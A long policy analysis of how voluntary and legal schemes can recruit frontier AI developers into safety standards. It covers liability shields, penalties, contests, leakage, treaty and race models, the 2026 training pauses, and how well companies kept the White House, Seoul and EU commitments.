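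Ball also accepts that the size of the reward affects sign-ups. A legislature could offer members a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care instead of full protection, but he thinks some companies might then decline to join. Nobody has estimated how many would. The number depends partly on how courts treat developers that stay out, because protection from lawsuits is worth only what the lawsuits would have cost. A state with strict liability rules can therefore offer a much larger reward than one whose courts rarely hold developers responsible, which has almost nothing to offer.

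A liability shield is probably worth most to the largest developers. Ball notes that plaintiffs tend to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another was more to blame. Large developers also have more customers who might misuse their models. If they account for most of the catastrophic risk, then a shield, unlike a fixed payment, appeals most to the companies a designer most wants to recruit.

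Connecticut has chosen something closer to California's evidence rule. The state enacted Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026). An April analysis of the bill by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) describes a pilot scheme that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. A developer can use verification under the scheme as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage from a risk that the verifier was approved to assess. It cannot use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. It also cannot use the evidence in a private suit if it behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required.

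The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a second bill, in May, that would replace the pilot's provisions with "substantially similar" ones. The April version calls for an evaluation by the end of 2028 that may cover how many companies took part. A count of participants would be a rare direct measurement of how developers respond to a modest legal reward, although eighteen months is a short time to recruit them.

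The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would make IVOs compulsory for some developers, relies on penalties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counted over three years. It must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain an IVO, which can demand its unredacted records at any time.

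| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 draft | No | Certificate gives a defence in civil lawsuits |
| SB 813 as signed | No | Audit is relevant evidence, but doesn't decide the case |
| Ball's proposal | No | Certificate blocks most claims over customers' misuse |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Verification is evidence in some private lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, above a size threshold | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

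Even a compulsory scheme has to make joining more attractive than staying out, because a company can break the law and pay the penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation lasting three years could cost about $1.1 billion, but that is only about a tenth of the least that a very large developer would have spent on AI over the same period. Penalties for several violations would add up, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Refusing to comply would therefore be a poor strategy for most companies, and the bill's penalties come close to removing the choice to stay out, at least for developers above the threshold.

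LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and lists it as pending in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Until then it is also a threat of the kind in Miyamoto's model, but an unusual one because parts of it would suit developers. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. A company facing different rules in California, New York and Illinois might prefer one federal law to a voluntary scheme that left those state rules in place.

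### When a reward for a low standard does harm

A legal reward can increase risk if it replaces a pressure that was already making developers careful. Suppose fear of lawsuits leads every developer to cut its risk by 20%. The government then offers complete protection from those lawsuits to any developer that cuts its risk by at least 10%. Every developer joins and, no longer fearing lawsuits, cuts its risk by only the required 10%. The scheme has full membership, but total risk is higher than it would be without the scheme.

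A scheme that shields its members from lawsuits needs to require more care than the threat of lawsuits would have produced. Nobody knows how much care that is for frontier AI, where courts have decided few relevant cases. The shield also leaves injured people to bear losses they could otherwise have sued over, and those losses don't appear in a count of members or in a government's budget.

Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to make developers careful. Most cases are dismissed or settled, and juries can award very different amounts for similar harms. He also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded, with the rest going to lawyers and other expenses.

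The point about unpredictable awards is stronger than the one about how much of the money reaches victims. If courts punish careful and careless developers almost alike, lawsuits cost companies a great deal but give them little reason to improve. A government could then shield companies from lawsuits in exchange for meeting a real standard, with little loss to safety. The share that reaches victims matters for compensation, but a company's incentive depends on how much it pays, not who receives it.

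Another reply is to limit the shield. Ball suggests that full protection could stop at a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer might get only a presumption of reasonable care, or nothing. This seems clearly better for catastrophic risk, since it keeps legal pressure on developers to prevent the largest harms. It might not deter many companies from joining, either. A company can't lose more than it owns, so protection from a claim far larger than its assets is worth little more to it than protection from a claim just large enough to bankrupt it.

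California's evidence rule avoids most of the danger because it takes away little legal pressure, but this also means developers have little reason to join. A designer can avoid this trade-off only by offering a benefit that doesn't weaken an existing safeguard, such as faster official approval or a government contract.

### Rewarding developers that exceed the standard

The rewards described so far go to any developer that meets the standard, and none gives developers a reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest that rewards greater compliance. A regulator sets a minimum level of compliance and bars any model below it. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the more compliant model in each pair. Developers can't recover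 what they spend on compliance, whether they win or lose.

When a scheme sets only a minimum, every developer that takes part spends just enough to meet it. The prize gives them a reason to spend more. Suppose developers' values for the prize are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. A developer that values it at 0.4 spends 0.16 more than the minimum and wins 80% of the time. Its expected prize is 0.32, so it is 0.16 better off on average after the extra spending. Half of the expected prize therefore goes into extra compliance, and the rest makes taking part more attractive.

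Bornstein and colleagues find, in calculations with two assumed distributions of company values, that adding the contest to the minimum raises participation by up to about 15% and spending on compliance by up to about 20%. Participation hardly changes when the minimum is very low, because nearly every developer takes part, or when it is very high, because almost none do.

These figures don't isolate the effect of competition, because developers in the contest can win a prize that those facing only a minimum never receive. Some of the increase in participation therefore comes from the larger reward. The model also treats compliance as a single number that the regulator measures accurately and that always rises with spending. Bornstein and colleagues support the link to spending with an image classifier that became fairer across racial groups as they added more varied training data, but making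 a classifier fairer is very different from preventing a catastrophe.

More importantly, their scheme is mandatory for any developer that wants to release a model, so "participation" means staying in the market. If developers could release their models without joining, the prize alone would not keep them in the scheme. The member that valued the prize least would expect to lose every comparison, so it would save money by leaving. The remaining member that valued it least would then be in the same position, and so on. A voluntary scheme would need to give every member that met the minimum some guaranteed benefit, with the prize on top.

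The contest would also work differently with only a handful of frontier developers. Random pairing could match the two safest against each other and leave one with nothing, while a much less safe developer won its pairing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest dividing the reward by rank instead. That is fairer, but a prize for being safer than one's rivals also gives each developer a reason not to share its safety methods.

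## How developers outside the scheme respond

A developer outside the scheme may change what it does in response to its rivals' restraint, though the examples so far have assumed that it carries on as before. It can free ride, benefiting from a lower chance of catastrophe without paying for any of the safety work. This mainly reduces sign-ups, since it is a reason to stay out. The developer can also overtake the members while they take time to be careful. That can leave the world less safe than it would have been without the scheme, because the most capable models then come from a company that never agreed to the standard.

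### Leakage

Leakage is the part of the risk removed from members that reappears among developers outside the scheme. As a fraction, it is

L = (rise in outsiders' risk) / (fall in members' risk)

and total risk falls by 1 − L times the fall in members' risk.

Suppose total risk is 100 units, half of it from members, and the standard cuts members' risk by 40%, or 20 units. If outsiders' risk then rises from 50 units to 58, leakage is 8/20, or 40%, and total risk falls by only 12 units. If outsiders' risk rises to 75, leakage is 125% and total risk increases by 5 units. If outsiders instead copy the members' safety methods and their risk falls to 46, leakage is −20% and total risk falls by 24 units.

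L is hard to measure because it compares the risk from outsiders with what that risk would have been without the scheme, which nobody can observe. If the risk rises, the cause may be improvements in outsiders' models rather than the scheme.

If leakage is the same at every standard, it makes a scheme less useful without changing which standard is best. If it grows as developers leave, the best standard is laxer. In the running example, the share of developers that stay out equals the standard, s. If leakage also equals s, total improvement is s(1 − s)², which is highest at a standard of 1/3, compared with 1/2 without leakage.

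### Why ambitious treaties stay small

Environmental economists have studied free riding for decades, because nobody can force a country to sign a treaty and countries that don't sign still get cleaner air. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental treaties would have either many signatories that promise little or a few that promise a lot. Climate negotiators have since confirmed this "with depressing regularity", according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*.

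*Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) shows how a lower target can produce more total effort. One of its examples, simplified here with round numbers, has ten identical countries. Each gains 1 from every unit of pollution any country cuts, and pays q²/2 to cut q units itself. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. Treaty members choose the cut that is best for them as a group, so each member of an n-country treaty cuts n units. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

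Only three countries sign the treaty. In a treaty of four, each member would cut 4 units. A member that left would save 7.5 by going back to cutting one unit. The other three would lower their own cuts to 3 units each, so the four countries' total would drop from 16 units to 10, and the leaver would lose 6. The saving is larger than the loss, so it leaves. In a treaty of three, a member that left would save 4 and lose 4, so no member has a reason to leave.

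Now let the treaty demand only a fraction of the cut that would be best for its members.

| Fraction of the members' best cut | Members out of ten | Cut per member | Total cut by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | – | 10 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 65% | 5 | 3.25 | 21.25 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 |

The cost of cutting rises with the square of the cut, so asking for smaller cuts greatly reduces what a country saves by leaving. In a fully ambitious treaty of five countries, a country that left would save 12 and lose 8. At 65% of that ambition, it would save about 4.8 and lose slightly more than that. Each member of the modest treaty still cuts a little more than in the treaty of three, because it acts on behalf of more countries. Even with every country in the treaty, the total cut of 35 units is far below the 100 that would be best for all of them.

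Members of a treaty that starts out strict also have to relax it a good deal before anyone else joins. At 79% of full ambition the treaty could keep four members, but a fourth country would be worse off inside it than free riding on the original three. In this example, two more countries have to join at once. Finus proves that, once a strict treaty exists, outsiders will join a more modest version only if total pollution falls as a result, and that every country is then better off.

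Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, goes further and considers only treaties that every country joins. He finds that if the usual assumption of rationality is weakened somewhat, countries often do better with the most beneficial target they will all accept than with a stricter treaty that fewer countries join. *Modesty Pays* keeps the usual assumption and allows for treaties that only some countries join. Finus and Maus (2008) develop the argument further in *Modesty May Pay!*, and they too conclude that modest targets can't achieve the best possible outcome.

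These models don't account for the fixed standard that a voluntary AI scheme normally has. In a treaty of the kind Finus describes, the remaining members cut less when one leaves, so the country that leaves loses some of the benefit of their cuts. A fixed standard stays the same whoever leaves. With a fixed standard in the ten-country example, any member that cuts more than one unit would gain by leaving, so the scheme would have no members. To attract them, it would need to offer a private reward, such as customers or legal protection, or a pledge that takes effect only when others join.

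### What put countries off ratifying

The treaty models treat ambition as a single number. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, split it into parts and tested each one. They read 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country, and recorded whether each had features such as numerical targets or monitoring. They then counted how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006. They used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely, and controlled for how long each treaty had been open and what kind of problem it addressed.

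| Treaty feature | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Help for all members | +79% |
| Help for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Specific targets deterred countries from joining, as the models predict, but monitoring and enforcement clauses didn't. This would suggest that an AI scheme loses more members by raising its standard than by checking compliance properly. But Bernauer and colleagues can't rule out that most of the monitoring and enforcement clauses were "little more than nominal", because they recorded only whether a clause was present, not how strong it was.

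Bernauer and colleagues also studied only treaties that governments had managed to negotiate. If negotiators drop demands that would drive countries away, a study of the remaining treaties will underestimate how much strictness deters countries from joining. The researchers acknowledge this and think they probably underestimate the effect of specific targets. The large effect of help for developing countries is more convincing, since it was strongest among the poorest countries, which had the most to gain. Frontier developers don't need money in the same way, but a smaller company might join a scheme that gave it access to testing tools or security expertise.

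The study gives every country equal weight, regardless of its share of pollution. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had 109 ratifications by 2006, well above the 64 the statistical model predicted, even though the United States had withdrawn.

### A race to be first

In the treaty models, a free rider saves money but doesn't take anything from the countries that cut pollution. A race adds a prize for finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

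A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that becomes slightly less careful has a slightly better chance of winning, but is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more enmity (e) or more teams (n), and rises with μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners.

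Information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its highest.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the 60% in the top row to 20%. These results are an argument for a voluntary scheme to publish whether a developer passed a safety test, but not how capable its unreleased models are. The argument is weaker if capability matters little and enmity is low, because teams that know everyone's capabilities can then be safer than teams that know only their own.

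When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at its maximum of 1, chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team could win by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that has signed up to a standard, but their rules can be applied to one. If the leader commits to a fixed safety level and a rival 0.3 behind does not, the rival wins by being slightly more than 0.3 less careful than the leader.

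| Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no commitment) | Leader | 70% | – |
| 0.4 | Rival | 90% | 129% |
| 0.6 | Rival | 70% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Rival | 50% | 71% |
| 1.0 | Rival | 30% | 43% |

A mild commitment is the worst choice here, because the leader loses the race and the rival has to skip nearly every safety precaution to win it. If the leader is very careful, the rival can win while being fairly careful itself. This assumes the rival knows exactly how far behind it is and wants to avoid a disaster. A rival that misjudged the gap or cared less about disasters would skip more precautions than it needed to.

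The leader would also have no reason to join, because it would give up a 30% chance of success and, at this level of enmity, get nothing in return.

### Pledges or blanket punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can pledge to be safe. Two teams compete over W rounds, sharing an income b each round in proportion to their speed. A careful team pays c for safety work and moves at speed 1, while a team that skips the work pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, v. The first to finish wins a prize B, and teams that tie share it. A team that skips safety work has a probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything.

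The table gives a team's average payoff per round, using Han and colleagues' main settings (B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5) and a 60% chance of disaster.

| Situation | Payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Careful team, careless rival | b/(v + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Careless team, careful rival | (1 − r)(vB/W + vb/(v + 1)) | 61 |
| Both are careless | (1 − r)(vB/2W + b/2) | 31 |

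A team earns more by skipping safety work whatever its rival does, yet both teams would be better off if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) made the same comparison for the leading AI companies.

With these settings, careful development needs outside support when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the same range as in the earlier model of private regulators.

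One remedy is blanket punishment, which slows down any team that skips safety work. The alternative is a pledge to be careful, which each team can offer before the race and which binds them if both agree. Only a team that breaks its pledge faces punishment, either from its rival or from an outside institution, so a team that never pledged can skip safety work freely.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that copy whichever strategies earn the most. Pledges beat blanket punishment in two situations:

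- **The risk is low and punishment is cheap and powerful.** Blanket punishment then forces teams to be careful where speed would be better for them. Under the pledge system, those teams decline to pledge and go ahead.
- **The risk is in the lower part of the range where care needs support, and punishment is weak or costly.** Many teams ignore blanket punishment, but fewer are careless when they can pledge.

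At higher risks, both systems make most teams careful. If punishment is weak, some teams also pledge and then cheat.

Pledges work in the simulation largely because a team that pledges will skip safety work too if its rival refuses to pledge. With the payoffs above, refusing earns 31, while a kept pledge earns about 51. If the rival stayed careful regardless, refusing would earn 61. Outsiders therefore join because of a threat to race, which is dangerous to carry out when the prize is a frontier AI model.

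Like the main scenario in the model of private regulators, this model counts only the harm that a disaster does to the team that causes it. It therefore overstates the range of risks in which society would want developers to hurry, and so overstates the advantage of letting teams opt out. Han and colleagues also assume that the race is short and between two teams, and that cheating is discovered while there is still time to slow the cheat down. They say the results extend to more than two teams, but teams in the simulation learn by copying winners over many races, and frontier developers may not have many races to learn from.

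### How far the treaty results apply to AI

Free riding probably causes less leakage in AI than one might expect. In Finus's main model it causes none, because an outsider pollutes the same amount whatever the members do. If AI developers' risks are independent, an outsider has slightly more reason to be careful when other companies are safer. Suppose the other developers together have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If an outsider cuts its own chance from 10% to 5%, the overall chance of a catastrophe falls by 4 percentage points. If the others have cut theirs to 4%, the same cut by the outsider lowers the overall chance by 4.8 points, because the others are less likely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

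An AI developer that skips a long review may well have the best model by the time the scheme's members finish their reviews. The members' safety work would then cover models that fewer people use. The treaty models don't include this kind of overtaking. A country that keeps polluting while its neighbours cut back doesn't become the world's leading economy within months.

This changes the case for broad but shallow agreements. A modest standard is more valuable in a race than in a treaty if it brings in the leader's closest rivals, because none of them can then gain by hurrying alone. If it attracts the leader but not those rivals, it could raise the chance of disaster, as the mild commitment did in the race example. Signing up a developer two years behind matters much less, since the leaders could slow down for months without being overtaken by it.

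The risk that outsiders overtake also depends on what the standard requires. A company can pay for better security or more testing staff without losing much time, whereas a mandatory delay slows it directly. If outsiders progress partly by copying the leader's published models, slowing the leader may slow them too.

Outsiders can copy safety methods too, which would make leakage smaller or even negative. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as part of Anthropic's strategy, which aims for a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. This is a statement of what the company wants, so it isn't evidence that rivals have followed. An outsider is most likely to copy a method that is cheap or makes its product better, such as a monitoring tool that also catches ordinary faults, but it has no such reason to copy a delay. Amodei also argues that investing in safety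 is no longer enough and that companies must slow down as well.

### Slowing down alone in 2026

Employees of frontier AI companies report the pressure that the race models describe. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of them said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

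Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Anthropic said that for a pause to hold, the leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. In its summary of a report on such a mechanism, Fudan University explains that a single lab that stops while competitors continue falls behind technically and commercially, without achieving its wider safety aims.

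One would expect a company in a prisoner's dilemma to make this offer, but a company that didn't want to slow down could make it too, because it commits the company to nothing until rivals accept. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the Scientific American article, didn't think the offer was a genuine call to slow down.

Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence because the company gave something up. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

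OpenAI had also paused some training on its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face had forced the pause, Axios reported in July. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, neither company would ever stop first. In practice, the companies evidently have some room for restraint, though OpenAI was reacting to an incident and both pauses were short.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, so one day's price is weak evidence of what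 a longer delay would cost it. But the jump does suggest that a developer can show restraint without investors punishing it at once.

The delay may still have done little to slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

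Lifland points out that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, and he doesn't attribute the small effect to rivals catching up, so it would be a mistake to count the rest of the six weeks as leakage. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the model will be safer when it arrives, which was the purpose of the delay. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

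The same forecasts suggest that a requirement's length is a poor predictor of how much it slows progress. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if developers did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but a scheme's designer could still reasonably choose a short wait before developers use models for AI research over a longer delay elsewhere.

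Competition from abroad limits how much a voluntary scheme can slow development. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a purely American scheme could delay its members by at most that long before an outsider had the most capable model. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei says little about international coordination in his essay, and Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could be enough. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe. If Lifland is right, even a scheme that every American developer joined would not provide enough time.

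## What AI companies have signed and kept since 2023

In most of the models above, a stricter scheme attracts fewer members unless the reward also grows. Frontier developers have been able to join five main voluntary schemes since 2023, so there is a short record to compare with that prediction.

| Scheme | What members promise | Who checks | Penalty | Who signed | Leading developers that didn't | Measured adherence |
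|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Testing, security, public reporting and five other things | Nobody | None | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft | xAI, all Chinese developers | Public evidence for 53% of promised actions |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework with limits on risk | No standard audit | None | 20 companies, including xAI and three Chinese firms | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | 12 of 20 published a framework |
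| EU code of practice, 2025 | Transparency, copyright and safety measures | EU AI Office | Fines under the AI Act, which applies to non-signatories too | 21 companies in full, xAI in part | Meta | No comparable score |
| Federal review framework, August 2026 | Early government access to some models, for up to 30 days | Federal officials | Unpublished | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Unclear | Outsiders can't measure it |
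| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor the company hires | None | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

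Only some of the commitments concern catastrophic risk. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model. Other commitments were to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, to study bias and privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

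The July clauses about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders could have released its next model without those clauses applying. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the scope for the September group to models more powerful than the company's own best. That wording would cover a company's next major model even if it was far behind the frontier.

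Wang and colleagues also made the first comprehensive study of whether the companies kept their promises. They turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for every item with enough evidence. News reports and leaks didn't count.

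The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged about 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%.

The first companies to sign may have scored higher for reasons other than commitment. Six of the seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, and those six had the six highest scores. Large developers have more models to report on and more staff to write the reports. Wang and colleagues add that some commitments didn't suit every signatory. Several companies in the study did little model development of their own, so a promise to guard model weights was less relevant to them, and they could score badly on it without having broken it in any serious sense.

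The overall score is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Red-teaming and weight security make up only six of the 30 items, so a company could fail all six and still score 80%.

Companies scored lowest by far on securing model weights, averaging 17% across the three items on this. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

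However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about its security. Some of the 11 probably had better security than their score suggests. But a company can confirm that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without telling thieves how it works, and Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without harming themselves. Since the scheme gave nobody the job of checking, outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has weak security or has chosen not to describe it.

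The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same point as one that began testing because it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future schemes require a public report after about six months, so that outsiders can see what each company did differently.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next pledge had a wider membership. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, co-chaired by Britain and South Korea, governments secured promises from leading developers to write safety frameworks, which explain how a company will keep the risks from its models tolerable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, lists xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI among the signatories, with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The number of signatories later stood at 20.

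As written, this promise was much stricter than the one in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes its central clause, in which companies agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below set thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a developer that expected the promise to be burdensome could choose one that its models were unlikely to reach. In terms of the earlier models, each member picks its own *s*, so it is unsurprising that companies with very different attitudes to safety could all sign.

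It is at least easy to check whether a company has published a framework. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the summit, so nine of the 17 companies that still had one to write (53%) did so. The eight without a framework included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

The pledge may not have led to all nine frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies announced more than half of all such frameworks in 2025. By then the EU and California were making frameworks a legal matter, so some companies may have written theirs with regulators in mind.

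The frameworks commit companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated all 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion.

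| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A scheme could demand three times as much as the typical framework using only practices that at least one company has already accepted. Companies still might not join it, because each presumably adopted the practices that were easiest for it and would find the full set much harder.

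Many of the weaknesses are in the frameworks' wording. Companies often write that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, without making clear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so a rival's dangerous release could loosen their own limits. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why.

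The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which the researchers took from an earlier proposal that some of them had helped to write. They accept that young companies will compare poorly with industries that have decades of practice. More importantly, they scored what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company could do more or less than it promises.

Nobody has good figures on how well AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside assessments remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there are no standard external audits.

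California's SB 53 may discourage clearer promises. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. A company can avoid the legal risk of promising to pause at a specific threshold by promising only to "consider" a pause.

### The EU code of practice

The EU code is stricter than the Seoul commitments because a company no longer decides alone what its framework contains. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU AI Office, the regulator for these models, a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. The reward for signing is also larger than in Seoul because the code is linked to the AI Act.

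Meta refused to sign any part of the code, which fits the idea that strictness reduces sign-ups. It had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments, which largely let it set its own level of effort, but outsiders set more of the code's terms. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, so it presumably decided that an easier way to prove compliance wasn't worth accepting those terms. Its refusal is therefore evidence about the code, and much weaker evidence that Meta would avoid safety rules in general.

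xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter is more informative, because it separates one part of a scheme from the rest. The same company looked at three chapters from the same sponsor at the same time, and accepted the one that deals with catastrophic risk. If the EU had offered the code only as a whole, it might have lost xAI's signature on safety because of a disagreement about copyright or transparency. For a scheme concerned with catastrophe, narrowing the scope in this way gives up very little.

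### The unpublished federal framework

Most of what outsiders know about the federal review framework of August 2026 comes from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026) collected their accounts two days after companies agreed to the framework, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

By these accounts, the framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), state of the art and a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from different parts of the administration will review it.

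The scheme would be stricter than its 30-day limit suggests, because the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with limited access for the company's own employees. Developers use new models internally, including for research, and a month without that use could be expensive even if David Sacks was right that the launch date wouldn't move. The restriction would also address the danger from unreleased models, which many other schemes miss. One such model, from OpenAI, was involved in the Hugging Face breach.

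The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. The omission may also help American companies that are trying to catch up, because they would face fewer checks than the leaders.

Some smaller developers were nevertheless unhappy to be left out, because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". If they are right, membership is valuable enough that some companies want to join but can't, much as in van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, where an industry club profits by limiting its numbers.

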